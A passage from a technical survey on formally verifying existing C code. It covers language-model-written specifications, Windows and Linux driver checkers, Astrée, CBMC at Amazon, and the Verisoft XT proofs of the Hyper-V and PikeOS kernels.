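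Mutation is a good test for vacuous contracts, but it cannot detect a wrong one. If the original code has a fault, one of the mutated versions may be the repaired program, and the contract then scores higher for rejecting it. The reference contracts don't help either, because three doctoral students drafted most of them from the implementations. For three programs, Ma and colleagues instead took the target properties from documentation and test suites, and SpecSyn's contracts proved 560 of those 608 properties. This is better evidence about intended behaviour. However, the students kept only targets that Frama-C could prove, so they would have discarded any intended property that the code violated.

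Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, set the intended behaviour in advance. VeriFast is a verifier based on separation logic, which keeps track of which parts of memory each function may access. This suits programs that use linked structures, but it requires many hints. One function that adds to a list has 16 lines of code and 34 lines of auxiliary annotation. The researchers removed the annotations from 303 C functions with known proofs and described each function's behaviour in one of three ways. Three models then had one attempt each to supply whatever was missing.

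| Description given to the model | Functions that passed VeriFast |
|---|---|
| Plain English | 24.6% |
| Formal contracts for the behaviour | 29.5% |
| Formal contracts plus further conditions the proof needs | 39.9% |
| All 2,727 attempts | 31.4% |

The success rate was only 11.4% for functions with loops. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which are well behind the models of late 2026, and they got no feedback from the verifier. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of what is possible now.

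The study's findings about whether models preserve meaning are likely to last longer. Given plain English descriptions, the models wrote contracts that were too weak in 114 of 909 cases. In another 43, they changed the meaning in some other way, left a contract out or duplicated it. Given formal contracts, they weakened only 2 of 1,818. In 9% of all attempts, they changed what the program did or left code that would not compile, so even a successful proof may be about a different program from the original. Two researchers independently judged whether each contract matched its description, and they disagreed more than 275 times over the English ones because the wording was ambiguous.

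### Contracts that have to work together

Even if every function in a library satisfies a sensible contract, the contracts may be too weak to verify programs that use the library. Li and colleagues give the example of a linked-list library whose `list_length` function counts elements in a C `int`, so its precondition requires the list to be short enough for the count to fit. A first contract for `list_push`, which adds an element, guarantees only that the result is some list. This is true and easy to prove. But a program that creates a list, pushes two elements and calls `list_length` cannot be verified, because the list's length is unknown after the first push. The contract has to guarantee that the result is the old list with the new element in front.

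Li and colleagues built Accord to find such gaps. In Accord, language models write both the library's contracts and a protocol for using it. The protocol describes which calls a user may make in each state and what each call leaves for the next. For example, when key generation fails in one cryptographic module, it may leave memory that the user must still free but must not use as a key. Accord proves in Rocq that every function meets its contract and that the contracts support every step of the protocol. Under the stated assumptions, a program that follows the protocol therefore causes no run-time errors inside the library.

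In Accord, the models first work from the top down, deriving contracts in English from the requirements and the callers' needs, and a person reviews them. The models then formalise the contracts from the bottom up, revising them when a proof fails, and a person reviews the result again. In seven cases, five of which had a protocol, Accord proved memory safety for all 259 functions that Li and colleagues had selected. The cases included parts of the cryptographic library openHiTLS. The proofs run to 500,617 lines of Rocq for 6,626 lines of C, or about 76 lines of proof per line of C, which few people would attempt by hand. On one module of 25 functions, an ordinary coding agent with the same model proved 11, and one with a persistent goal proved 19. The contracts these agents wrote also had defects.

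Some requirements do not fit into function contracts. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*, Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026) wrote contracts for two software modules from Scania trucks, starting from informal requirements. A module can satisfy all its function contracts and still call a forbidden function in another module, or read a sensor before initialising it. They therefore added a contract for the module as a whole, which lists the outside functions it may call and restricts the order of those calls, and a tool to check the code against it.

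Restrictions on the order of calls can also conceal faults, as Accord's work on another openHiTLS module showed. The module implements SLH-DSA, a signature scheme, and one of its functions stores a buffer of random bytes. Accord generated a contract that required the user to choose an algorithm before calling this function. The function's own proof didn't need that condition, so a reviewer looked at what it excluded. Before the user chooses an algorithm, the expected buffer length is 0, and the function accepts an empty buffer. Choosing the algorithm afterwards raises the expected length to 16 but doesn't change the buffer, so a later call reads 16 bytes from an empty buffer. With the precondition in place, a proof would have succeeded and the fault would have remained. The library's developers removed the fault in August 2026.

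A person had to find it by asking whether users could reasonably be expected to obey the condition. Li and colleagues estimate that such review took 25.65 hours across the seven cases, with no more than eight hours for any one case. They acknowledge that reviewers can still overlook a missing requirement or an unjustified restriction.

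## Checking one property automatically: device drivers and embedded code

Most of the effort described so far goes into stating everything a program should do. An engineer can avoid much of that effort by checking a single property, such as that the program never acquires a lock it already holds. An automatic tool can often check this without annotations. Engineers only have to write the rule once, even if thousands of programs must obey it.

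Windows device drivers are the best-known case. A driver connects a device to the operating system, and most Windows drivers run inside the kernel, where one fault can crash the machine. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) cites a figure of 85% for the share of Windows XP crashes caused by driver bugs.

Microsoft Research started the SLAM project in 2000 to check whether C programs use an interface correctly. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) explains why drivers suited SLAM. Most drivers have fewer than 100,000 lines, they share an interface of more than 800 functions, and most of the interface's rules concern the order of calls and depend little on data. Static Driver Verifier (SDV) combines the SLAM engine with a set of rules and a model of Windows, so that driver developers can use it without knowing anything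 about formal verification.

### A lock rule, step by step

A lock protects data that several activities share. A driver must acquire and release it in strict alternation, because a driver that acquires a lock it already holds may wait for itself forever. This fragment, simplified from an example by Ball and colleagues, handles waiting requests one at a time:

```
do {
    acquire_lock();
    old = count;
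    if (request_waiting()) {
        release_lock();
        finish_request();
        count = count + 1;
    }
} while (count != old);
release_lock();
```

The code is correct. If a request was waiting, the driver has released the lock and increased `count`, so the loop repeats and acquires the lock again. If no request was waiting, `count` is unchanged, so the loop ends with the lock still held, and the last line releases it.

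To prove this, SDV first adds the rule to the program. It introduces a variable that records whether the driver holds the lock. At each call that acquires or releases the lock, it inserts a check that jumps to an error routine if the call is out of order. The driver obeys the rule if no run can reach the error routine.

SDV then reduces the driver to a Boolean program, which has the same branches, loops and calls, but whose variables can only be true or false. The first version has one variable, `locked`. SDV removes every statement that cannot affect `locked` and replaces every condition that doesn't mention it with a free choice between true and false. The middle column shows this version, and the right-hand column shows a later one.

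| Driver | First Boolean program | Second Boolean program |
|---|---|---|
| `acquire_lock()` | error if `locked`, otherwise set it to true | the same |
| `old = count` | nothing | set `changed` to false |
| `if (request_waiting())` | take either branch | take either branch |
| `release_lock()` | error if not `locked`, otherwise set it to false | the same |
| `finish_request()` | nothing | nothing |
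| `count = count + 1` | nothing | if `changed` is false, set it to true; otherwise it may take either value |
| `while (count != old)` | repeat or stop | repeat if `changed` is true |

A model checker searches all states of the first Boolean program and finds a path to the error. On this path, the program acquires the lock, skips the `if`, repeats the loop and acquires the lock again. SDV then checks whether the C code could follow the same path. The assignment `old = count` makes the two variables equal, and they stay equal because the path skips the only line that changes `count`. But the loop repeats only if they differ, so the C code cannot follow this path and the error is a false alarm.

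SDV doesn't report this error path. It adds a second Boolean variable, `changed`, for the fact behind the contradiction, `count != old`, and rebuilds the Boolean program. Whenever the new program reaches the end of the loop body, exactly one of `locked` and `changed` is true, so the lock is free if the loop repeats and the driver still holds it if the loop stops. The search finds no path to the error. The Boolean program allows everything the C program can do, and more, so the proof also holds for the C program.

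The technique is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It works when a rule depends on only a few facts about the program. With one Boolean variable, a driver of 100,000 lines has about 200,000 states, which is easy to search. In a test on 26 sample drivers, SDV needed an average of eight variables at each point in the program. Half of the runs that used this process finished within two rounds. SDV may keep adding facts forever, however, so it stops after a time limit.

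### The hand-written model of Windows

A driver has no main program. Windows calls it at various entry points, and the driver calls Windows functions. SDV analyses the driver without the Windows source code, so SDV's developers wrote a substitute for Windows in C. It consists of a harness, which calls the driver's entry points in the ways Windows might, and stubs, which stand in for the Windows functions. For example, the stub for a function that reserves a hardware channel only returns "success" or "insufficient resources". SDV follows both possibilities at every call, so it covers the error handling that tests seldom reach.

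The team kept this model as simple as the rules allowed, and sometimes it was too simple. For example, if two Windows functions always succeed or fail together but their stubs succeed or fail independently, SDV reports faults that cannot happen. Ball and colleagues traced the false alarms they investigated to the model or the rules.

The rules took more than three years to develop. Kernel experts often disagreed about the finer points, so the team would write a rule, show the experts the resulting alarms, and revise it. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, a retrospective by SLAM's developers, quotes a senior manager as saying that "it takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules". Writing rules became easier with practice. The version released with Windows 7 had more than 210 rules, and engineers and interns with no background in formal verification had written or revised about 150 of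 them. Recovering a specification was still hard work, but the resulting rules could be used to check thousands of drivers.

The retrospective also allows a rare comparison between an old interface and one designed with verification in mind. Microsoft wrote the rules for the Windows Driver Model (WDM) long after designing the interface, but wrote the rules for its successor, the Windows Driver Framework (WDF), during the design. When a WDF rule was awkward to express, the designers tried to change the interface.

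| | WDM, rules written afterwards | WDF, rules written during design |
|---|---|---|
| Reported defects that were real | 90% | 98% |
| Checks that gave no result | 3.5% | 0.04% |

WDF drivers are also smaller and simpler, so the early rules don't deserve all the credit.

### Faults, false alarms and wrong passes

In 2006, Ball and colleagues ran SDV on 126 drivers that had been in use for years and that Windows kernel experts had reviewed. It reported 206 defects. The researchers checked 65 of the defects with the drivers' developers, and 53 were real.

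One of the real faults was in the Windows XP driver for the parallel port. If a program closed the port just as the user pulled the laptop out of its docking station, the driver reported to Windows twice that the same request was complete. By the second report, Windows might already have reused the request's memory for something else. Code reviews and extensive testing had missed this fault, probably because the two events had to happen at almost the same time.

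SDV improved considerably after that. *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) compares two releases on 69 WDM drivers. In the older release, 31 of 157 reported defects were false, and in the newer one, 2 of 512. The newer release's false-alarm rate is much lower than the 10% in the retrospective, possibly because the test set included drivers with deliberately inserted faults. Microsoft required its own drivers to pass SDV before shipping with Windows 7. SDV found 270 real faults in 140 drivers that all the other tools had already checked.

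The new engine also revealed that the old engine had reported some passes without a valid proof, because it sometimes excluded behaviour that the driver had. In 64 checks, the old engine reported a pass but the new one timed out or ran out of memory. The SLAM2 team had strong evidence that these passes were unsound, though they did not investigate each one. SDV has no small core like a proof assistant's, so anyone who relies on a pass has to trust the whole engine.

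Even a sound pass depends on large assumptions. SDV assumes that the driver never writes through a stray pointer. It follows one thread at a time, so it misses faults that need two threads to occur. It treats integers as unbounded, so it can miss overflows like the one in Java's binary search. It also cannot show that a driver ever finishes a request.

### Linux drivers

Linux makes the same approach harder because its code changes quickly. Version 5.7.7 of the kernel had about 27 million lines, of which developers had added 2.6 million in one year. In *Klever*, Zakharov, Novikov and Shchepetkov (2023) describe a framework they developed at the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS) to prepare such a program for automatic verifiers.

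Klever divides the kernel into fragments, usually loadable modules such as drivers. It generates a model of each fragment's surroundings, adds a set of rules, and passes the result to CPAchecker, an open-source verifier for C. One set of rules concerns the counter that records how many users a module has. Klever adds its own counter and reports an error if the module lowers the count without first raising it, or finishes with a nonzero count. According to ISP RAS's *LDV. A technology for static verification of Linux kernel drivers*, the verdict for each driver and rule is "Safe", "Unsafe" or "Unknown".

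Klever does not modify the kernel's source files, which makes it easier to move to a new kernel version, but its models still need maintenance. For example, when Linux 3.15 changed the return type of one small function, Klever needed a second version of the file that connects the function to its model.

A "safe" result is also limited because Klever's model misses some possible orders of events. A faithful model would let events in the surroundings happen in parallel, but the verifiers could not handle that when checking memory safety or rules like the one above, so Klever puts the events in sequence. Zakharov and colleagues observe that a rough model is enough to find bugs, but good verification results need a precise one.

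Kernel developers have acknowledged more than 400 faults that this work uncovered. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) reports that CPAchecker helped find over 240 bugs in Linux drivers. The two totals probably overlap, since Klever uses CPAchecker.

### Flight-control code at Airbus

Some properties need no rules because they apply to every program. No program should divide by zero, read outside an array or overflow a number by accident. Abstract interpretation can prove that a program has no such errors, but the analyser has to track the right kinds of fact to avoid false alarms. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10 and the program sets y to x. An analyser that records only a range for each variable calculates a range of −10 to 10 for x − y, although the difference is always 0. It then raises a false alarm for a division by x − y + 1, which is always 1.

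Astrée is an abstract interpreter that researchers in Paris developed for Airbus flight-control software. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues described it in 2003 in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*. The analyser they started with raised 1,200 false alarms on a C program of 132,000 lines. They examined the causes and extended the analyser to track the kinds of facts it had missed, such as limits on the difference between two variables. That left 11 alarms, and only 3 on some versions of the program. Later that year, Astrée analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 and raised no alarms, which proved that the software had none of the kinds of run-time errors Astrée checks for.

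Digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, show what this tuning involved. A filter computes each output from its two previous outputs, x and y, and a new input t, for example:

> next output = 1.5x − 0.7y + t

The output stays small, but an analyser that records only that x and y lie between −M and M cannot show this. Given only those ranges, the next output could be as large as 2.2M plus the input, so the computed bound more than doubles at every pass and the analyser soon reports a possible overflow. The quantity x² − 1.5xy + 0.7y², however, shrinks to 70% of its value at each pass when the input is zero, and stays below a fixed limit when the inputs are limited. Astrée's developers extended it to bound quantities of this form, which describe an ellipse, and the alarms about filters disappeared.

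Adding such a specialised fact was worthwhile because the code was regular. Tools had generated much of it from engineers' diagrams, so the same few patterns recurred and one improvement could remove many alarms. The program read its sensors, computed, wrote its outputs and waited for the next clock tick. It used no recursion and allocated no memory while running. Nobody had written it for Astrée, but it already followed restrictions much like those the seL4 programmers chose for their proof. The same amount of tuning would probably achieve far less on a typical desktop program.

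### Bounded model checking at Amazon

SLAM and Astrée analyse more behaviour than the program really has, whereas a bounded model checker analyses less, because it unrolls loops only up to a fixed limit. It turns the unrolled program into a logical formula and uses a solver to look for inputs that violate the property. The PikeOS researchers proposed using a bounded model checker as a quick check on draft contracts. Amazon Web Services uses the open-source bounded model checker CBMC as a main method of verifying C code.

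*Model Checking Boot Code from AWS Data Centers* (Cook, Khazem and colleagues, 2018) reports a proof of memory safety for the first code that runs when Amazon's servers start. Byron Cook had earlier worked on SDV at Microsoft. Amazon has since applied the method to other existing code, including encryption libraries. To check a function, an engineer writes a short harness that calls it with arbitrary inputs up to a chosen size. The proof can then run again automatically whenever the code changes.

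The result depends on the chosen size. For the binary search in the opening section, an engineer might limit the array to 15 elements. The loop then makes at most four passes, and CBMC can confirm that four are enough, so the result is a complete proof for arrays of up to 15 elements. The proof doesn't cover the array of 1.1 billion bytes that crashed Java's version. If the engineer instead allowed any length but examined only two passes, CBMC could find the overflow, because it can occur on the second pass, but would prove nothing about later passes.

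Binary search is an easy case because a bound of 31 passes covers every run on any array with a 32-bit length. A loop that copies a buffer one byte at a time may need billions of passes. An engineer can check it for buffers of a few dozen bytes and argue that larger ones behave the same way. That argument is often convincing, but the proof covers only the buffer sizes that were checked.

### One person-month on PolarSSL, and the objection

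PolarSSL was a widely used C library for SSL, the protocol behind secure web connections. *The case for formal verification of existing software* (Cuoq, 2013) describes analysing it with Frama-C in about one person-month. The aim was to show that the library has no undefined behaviour, which means it never performs an operation to which the C standard gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. Cuoq also checked which inputs affect each cryptographic function's result. This could expose an encryption function that ignores its key, but not one that uses the key wrongly.

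Checking one property falls far short of proving correctness. A library can be free of undefined behaviour and still encrypt badly, and a printer driver can obey every SDV rule and never print a page. Cuoq concedes that the project is narrower in scope than seL4 or CompCert and doesn't aim for the same kind of functional correctness. But somebody verifying existing software can choose a component that millions of people already use. Those people receive the verified version without changing anything, and it works with the same compilers and devices as before. For the pattern of use that the analysis covers, nobody should ever have to fix another bug of this kind.

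Checking only for undefined behaviour, such as memory errors, is a good approach where attackers are the main worry. *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* (Lahiri, Lal and colleagues, 2020) cites studies that attribute as much as 70% of the security bugs in Microsoft's products to memory safety. The approach is weaker for logic errors, because a library can accept a forged certificate without any undefined behaviour.

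AdaCore's *Formal Verification of Legacy Code* (2016) gives an example of what a fuller specification can add. `Get_Line`, a standard Ada function that reads a line of text, had worked for ten years when one of AdaCore's partners reported a failure. The function raised an error instead of returning the text if the last line of a file had no newline and was a particular length, such as 499 or 500 characters. A colleague of AdaCore's verification team fixed the bug, then challenged the team to check the repaired code.

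The team began with a precondition that forbids calling the line-reading routines when the file has already ended. The prover could not establish it at one of the calls, which showed that the fix was incomplete. They then wrote a contract for the whole behaviour, which requires the returned text to match the file and reading to stop at a newline, at the end of the file or when the caller's buffer is full. To state this, they had to represent the file and the reading position as variables that exist only for the proof. They also wrapped a C memory-copying function so they could give it a contract.

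The attempt exposed two more faults. In some cases `Get_Line` returned the wrong number of characters, and if the caller supplied an empty buffer, it left one of its results unset. A programmer had introduced both in 2010 while making the function faster, and had written, "No change in behavior and good coverage already, so no test case required." A check for run-time errors might have caught the unset result, but probably not the wrong count.

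After these repairs, the team proved a slightly simplified version of `Get_Line` that omits the handling of page marks. The proof assumes that the underlying C functions satisfy their contracts, which the team tested but did not prove. `Get_Line` is one short function, whereas the full proofs of existing kernels in the next section apply the same method to thousands of lines.

### The tools in 2026

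CPAchecker, Astrée and CBMC remain in use. CBMC also underlies Kani, a verifier that Amazon developed for Rust. These tools are no longer the only way to do this kind of verification on existing code, because language models have also begun to write crash-freedom proofs for existing libraries.

SDV has fared worse. By 2020, it still did not properly support audio, camera or file-system filter drivers, because modelling a new class of driver took weeks to months of work with specialists. Lahiri and colleagues worked around this with checks that ignore an alarm if some reasonable assumption about Windows would rule it out. These checks found 112 real faults in tests on nearly a thousand drivers, but they were no longer meant to prove that a driver was free of such faults.

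Microsoft has since retired SDV. Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier* page lists it as unsupported and absent from the driver kit for Windows 24H2, and anyone who still wants it needs a kit from October 2023. Its replacement is CodeQL, which treats source code as a database and searches it for patterns. A search that finds nothing does not prove that the errors are absent, so driver certification now relies on weaker evidence than when Microsoft required SDV.

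CodeQL cannot read SDV's rules directly either. Microsoft plans to rewrite more of them as CodeQL queries, according to its *SDV Deprecation Announcement*. Driver developers who replied to the announcement complained that SDV had become difficult to run, and few regretted losing it. One said the older tools had started to miss serious errors they used to catch.

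## Proving commercial kernels as they stand: Hyper-V and PikeOS

The automatic tools in the previous section did not require changes to existing code, but each proved only a few kinds of property. The German research project Verisoft XT (2007 to 2010) aimed to prove functional correctness, also without changing the code. Its targets included two commercial kernels: Microsoft's Hyper-V, which lets several operating systems share one machine, and PikeOS, the embedded microkernel with the ambiguous priority call.

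### Aims, money and size

Bormer (2014), in *Advancing Deductive Program-Level Verification for Real-World Application*, traces the aims of Verisoft XT to an earlier project, Verisoft, which started in 2003. Its researchers built a whole computer system and proved it correct, from the processor through a compiler and a microkernel up to an email program. They simplified some components to make the proofs easier, and the finished email program updated its screen too slowly for practical use. Verisoft XT therefore set out to verify single, larger pieces of software that people already used, rather than a whole system.

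The German research ministry funded the project, which brought together twelve industrial partners and six universities. In the 2009 talk *HOL-Boogie*, Wolff gives a budget of 24 million euros and about 100 person-years of work. These figures also cover other subprojects, including one on car electronics, so they are not the cost of the Hyper-V proof alone.

Hyper-V is a hypervisor, which turns one real computer into several virtual ones. Wolff says the intended theorem is that an emulated x86 processor behaves like a standard one, except for timing.

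Published figures for the size of Hyper-V differ by a factor of two. *VCC*, by Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues, gives 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly. Wolff gives 50,000 lines for both together, and Microsoft Research gives about 60,000 on its project page. The *VCC* and Wolff figures both date from 2009, so growth in the code can hardly explain the gap between them. The cause is probably different counting rules, since including comments, blank lines and header files can easily double a total.

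The assembly figures vary as well. *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification*, a survey Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz wrote after the project, mentions 14,000 lines of macro assembly, which is assembly code with abbreviations that a tool expands. That may be a count after expansion. In the largest file for which *Vx86* (Maus, Moskal and Schulte) gives sizes, expansion made the text five times as long. Even by the lowest count, Hyper-V was more than five times the size of seL4.

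The code was also hard to verify relative to its size. Each virtual machine manages its own page tables, which map the addresses programs use to places in memory. Hyper-V had to translate the results again, so it kept its own tables that combined both translations. Simple methods of maintaining such tables can slow some workloads down by 50% or more, so Hyper-V used a very large algorithm with dozens of tricky optimisations. A team writing new software to be verified could have looked for a simpler design, but the Verisoft XT team had to verify the existing one.

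### How VCC works

Microsoft developed the verifier VCC during the project. Engineers write annotations into the C source as macros, and a compiler setting removes them, so the shipped program stays the same. Each function's contract gives its preconditions, its postconditions and a list of what the function may change.

Annotations can include ghost variables and ghost code, which exist only for the proof. Ghost code can read the program's data but cannot change it. For example, an engineer might use a ghost variable to represent a linked list as a set.

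A pointer in C can point almost anywhere, so a verifier needs a way to rule out most of the effects a write might have. VCC divides memory into objects, usually C structures, each of which belongs to a thread or to another object. A thread may make ordinary changes only to data it owns, and it must open an object before changing it. Opening an object suspends its invariant, which VCC checks when the thread closes the object.

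Requiring a thread to own data before changing it is too strict for data that several threads change at once. C programmers mark such data `volatile`, and VCC lets any thread update it in a single indivisible step without owning it. The invariant must then restrict how the data may change as well as which values it may have, so VCC supports invariants over two successive states. For instance, a rule that a counter never decreases compares its values before and after a step.

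A thread also needs to rely on facts about shared data while other threads are running. It records such a fact in a ghost object called a claim. VCC allows a thread to create a claim only if the fact is true and stays true whatever permitted actions other threads take. The claim also prevents any thread from opening or destroying the objects it depends on.

### An annotated lock

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a lock that admits either any number of readers or one writer. This is a simplified version, with the annotations partly in words:

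```
struct Lock {
    volatile long state;   // top bit: a writer has asked for the lock
                           // other bits: number of readers
    ghost bool writing;    // a writer has the data to itself
    ghost object data;     // whatever the lock protects
    ghost object token;    // each reader, and a waiting writer,
                           // has one claim on it

    invariant: if not writing, the lock owns data, and
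               claims(token) = readers + (1 if the write bit is set)
    invariant: if writing, readers = 0, the write bit is set,
               and claims(token) = 0
    invariant: if the write bit was set before a step, the step
               does not add readers, and it clears the bit
               only if writing was true before the step
}

acquire_exclusive(lock)
    // requires: a claim that the lock exists and is initialised
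    // ensures:  the calling thread owns data
{
    do {
        before = atomic_or(&lock.state, WRITE_BIT);
        // ghost, in the same step: if the bit was clear,
        // create a claim on token
    } while (before & WRITE_BIT);

    do {
        readers = lock.state & READER_BITS;
        // ghost, in the same step: if readers = 0, destroy the
        // claim, take data from the lock and set writing
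    } while (readers > 0);
}
```

The function `atomic_or` sets the write bit and returns the previous value of `state` in one indivisible step. If the bit was already set, another writer set it first, and the thread tries again. Once the thread has set the bit itself, it waits for the readers to leave.

Other threads can run between these two loops, so VCC discards all facts about `state`. The claim preserves the one fact the proof needs, that the write bit is still set. While the claim exists, `claims(token)` is at least 1, so `writing` must be false, and no thread may clear the bit or add a reader. When the number of readers reaches 0, this thread's claim is the only one left. Destroying it brings `claims(token)` to 0, as the invariant requires, and the thread can take the data.

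If a programmer left out the loop that waits for readers, VCC would reject the function, because it could not prove that `readers` is 0 when `writing` becomes true. The proof does not show that the writer ever gets the lock, since a reader might never leave.

An object's invariant may refer to other objects, so VCC might have to recheck the whole kernel after every change. To avoid this, VCC checks once, in advance, that each invariant still holds after any step that respects the invariants of the objects the step changes. VCC then only has to check the objects that a piece of code modifies.

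VCC translates the annotated function into Boogie, a small verification language. The Boogie tool turns that into logical formulas, and the automatic prover Z3 tries to prove them. Z3 may succeed, find a possible violation, or run without reaching an answer.

### What the team proved about Hyper-V

The team changed VCC's method in late 2008 and had to redo its Hyper-V annotations from scratch. By June 2009, fourteen verification engineers had added about 13,500 lines of annotations and verified about 350 functions, which Cohen and colleagues equate with about 20% of the code. The team averaged two functions a day, or about one per engineer every seven days. VCC had also accepted the team's invariants for about 150 data structures or groups of data structures.

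At that rate, the other 80% would have taken more than two years. The tools were getting faster, so the rate may have risen, but the remaining functions may also have been harder.

The survey reports that the project ended in 2010 with "crucial and tricky portions" of Hyper-V verified. Bormer lists published proofs of an algorithm for the combined page tables, of communication between processes, and of code that simulates the processor's cache of address translations. The survey says the page-table proofs cover only tables that processors do not share. Neither Bormer nor the survey says what percentage of Hyper-V was verified in the end. The survey lists the main theorem, that the virtual machines behave like real ones, among the problems still to be solved.

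Researchers in the same project did verify a much smaller hypervisor. *Completing the Automated Verification of a Small Hypervisor* (Paul, Schmaltz and Shadrin, 2012) extended an earlier proof of its C code to cover its assembly code. Researchers used this hypervisor to test and improve VCC, but Alkassar points out that it shares no code or specifications with Hyper-V.

### What the team proved about PikeOS

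The PikeOS kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines, and on the PowerPC processors the team used, about a tenth of the code is assembly. The team considered only one processor core, so concurrency could arise only from interrupts and from the kernel suspending one thread to run another.

Baumann and colleagues began with functions that used no hardware features and depended on little else. They then verified a simple system call, including the assembly code it used, under the assumption that nothing could interrupt it. After VCC gained support for concurrency, they moved on to calls that the kernel can suspend. In these proofs, each stretch of code between two possible suspensions counts as one step of an abstract model, and invariants connect the model to the real data. They also verified parts of the memory manager.

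At the time, SYSGO, the company that makes PikeOS, announced that a "formal proof of correctness of PikeOS" was under way. Baumann and colleagues later wrote that they had verified only some core parts of the kernel in the time available. They expected that enough staff could verify the rest, because they had found a way to specify every relevant feature. That is plausible, but they also found that effort grows faster than the number of modules, so the effort spent on the finished parts is a poor guide to how much the rest would take.

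### What made the work slow

PikeOS has few of the complex algorithms that the researchers had expected to be a major difficulty. SYSGO keeps each function short so that the code is easy to maintain and certify. The kernel's behaviour therefore comes from many small functions working together on the same data, and an engineer has to think about several contracts at once to get one of them right.

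VCC requires a contract even for trivial functions. For example, one PikeOS function restores the processor's earlier interrupt-enable setting by reading a register, changing one bit and writing the register back. Its contract repeats this operation on a ghost copy of the register and adds lines specifying what the function may change. User programs never call the function directly, so its contract is purely auxiliary.

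Shared data also makes it hard to choose a good abstract description. PikeOS uses the same kind of linked list for the scheduler's queues, where order matters, and for a task's children, where it doesn't, so one can't tell from the list code alone whether to describe a list as a sequence or a set.

Failed proofs took up much of the engineers' time and generally ran longer than successful ones. VCC needed about 25 seconds for an average function and about 2,000 for the slowest. One successful proof once took 50,000 seconds, or almost 14 hours, before improvements reduced it to under 1,000. Cohen and colleagues found that waits of more than a minute reduced productivity, and that functions needing an hour or more were practically impossible to work on.

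Failed proof attempts were often hard to interpret. In Bormer's example, VCC could not prove that there is an integer equal to 1 without a hint telling the prover which number to try. Even the order of the invariants could decide whether a proof succeeded. VCC's tools for inspecting failures covered only the function being checked, but the mistake might be in another function's contract.

Both the PikeOS code and the verifier, VCC, changed during the project. The PikeOS team at first copied SYSGO's changes into the version it was verifying, but later froze that version. Proving the current product would then have meant adapting the annotations to all the later changes at once. The kernel's interface stayed stable, though, because customers used PikeOS in safety-critical systems. The changes to VCC were more disruptive because its developers replaced the way it represented memory, and the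 PikeOS team had to translate its existing annotations.

Some of these problems, especially its slowness, were specific to VCC at the time. But a faster prover would not remove the dependencies between functions, which are part of the kernel's design.

### What the C code takes for granted

A proof about C source assumes that the program runs as the C language describes. For a kernel, this is nearly circular, because C code relies on a working stack and on memory that keeps what the program stores in it, but the kernel sets up its stacks and page tables largely in C. Verifiers have to prove separately that the kernel sets them up correctly and never breaks them later.

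Multiple processors create another gap. Suppose x and y are both 0. One processor writes 1 to x and then reads y, while another writes 1 to y and then reads x. If the steps happened one at a time in some order, at least one processor would read a 1. On x86 processors, both can read 0, because each write may wait in a buffer while the next read goes ahead. VCC assumes that steps happen in order. This assumption is safe if every processor empties its buffer between writing one shared variable and reading another, but in 2009 VCC did not yet check that they did.

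The meaning of C code also depends on compiler settings. The C standard does not define what happens when a signed integer overflows, so a compiler may assume that this never happens and delete a test such as `x + 1 < x`. GCC's `-fwrapv` option makes signed integers wrap around on overflow, so the test works. A verifier that follows the standard will reject code that relies on this option, while one that assumes wrap-around will accept it. In the second case, the proof no longer applies if someone later compiles the kernel without the option. Engineers verifying existing code therefore need to know exactly how its developers build it.

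By 2013, researchers had worked out much of the theory connecting C proofs to real machines, mostly on paper. Nobody had yet proved that VCC was sound, and its annotation language did not have a complete mathematical definition. VCC also relied on some 400 axioms about C and memory, and a mistake in one could make a false proof succeed.

### Assembly translated to C

Hyper-V uses assembly for instructions that C cannot express and for routines that must be fast. Maus and colleagues wrote a tool, Vx86, that translates each assembly instruction into C statements on variables that represent the processor's registers. VCC then checks the result as it would any other C program.

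Their example is a Hyper-V routine that fills a 4,096-byte page with zeros. It writes 64 bytes on each pass of a loop:

| Instruction | Effect of the C translation |
|---|---|
| `xor eax, eax` | set `rax` to 0 and update the processor's flags |
| `mov edx, 64` | set `rdx`, the loop counter, to 64 |
| `mov [rcx], rax` | write eight zero bytes at the address in `rcx` |
| `add rcx, 64` | move the address forward by 64 bytes and update the flags |
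| `dec edx` | subtract 1 from the counter and set the zero flag if the result is 0 |
| `jnz` | repeat the loop unless the zero flag is set |

The real routine makes eight writes per pass, some after the address has moved, because this order suits the processor. The engineer adds an invariant that all bytes up to the current position are zero, and VCC verifies the routine in about a second. An automatic prover handles this kind of awkward ordering well, though people find it hard to follow.

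Maus and colleagues applied Vx86 to about 4,000 lines, or roughly 90% of Hyper-V's assembly by their count. They verified that the code uses only valid memory, avoids unintended overflow, and handles the stack correctly during calls and interrupts. They proved functional correctness for only a few routines. The other 10% of the assembly might run concurrently, which Vx86 could not handle.

These results depend on the translation being right. The researchers based it on their own reading of the Intel and AMD manuals and wanted hardware developers to review it. They also assumed that C functions calling assembly never keep variables in registers. Optimising compilers normally do keep variables there, so this assumption would need its own justification. The method also could not verify code that switches threads by changing the stack pointer, which is one of the main reasons a kernel needs assembly.

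### Verifying the compiled program

Another approach is to verify the binary, the machine code that the processor runs. The proof doesn't depend on the compiler or its settings, and the same method covers C, assembly and library code. But a binary no longer contains the types, data structures and control flow of the source. For example, a C function might set the `priority` field of a thread, while the binary writes four bytes at an offset from an address in a register. The engineer has to work out what those bytes mean before stating anything useful about them. Recompiling can also change the binary even if the source hasn't changed.

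Tahat, Joshi and colleagues took a step in this direction in *Scalable Translation Validation of Unverified Legacy OS Code*, with 127 functions from Google's Zircon kernel and 243 from Linux. They translated part of ARM's machine-readable definition of its processor instructions into the proof assistant PVS and compared the result with a processor emulator on many generated cases. They then used a reverse-engineering tool to decode the functions' compiled ARM code, translated that into PVS, and checked this translation too.

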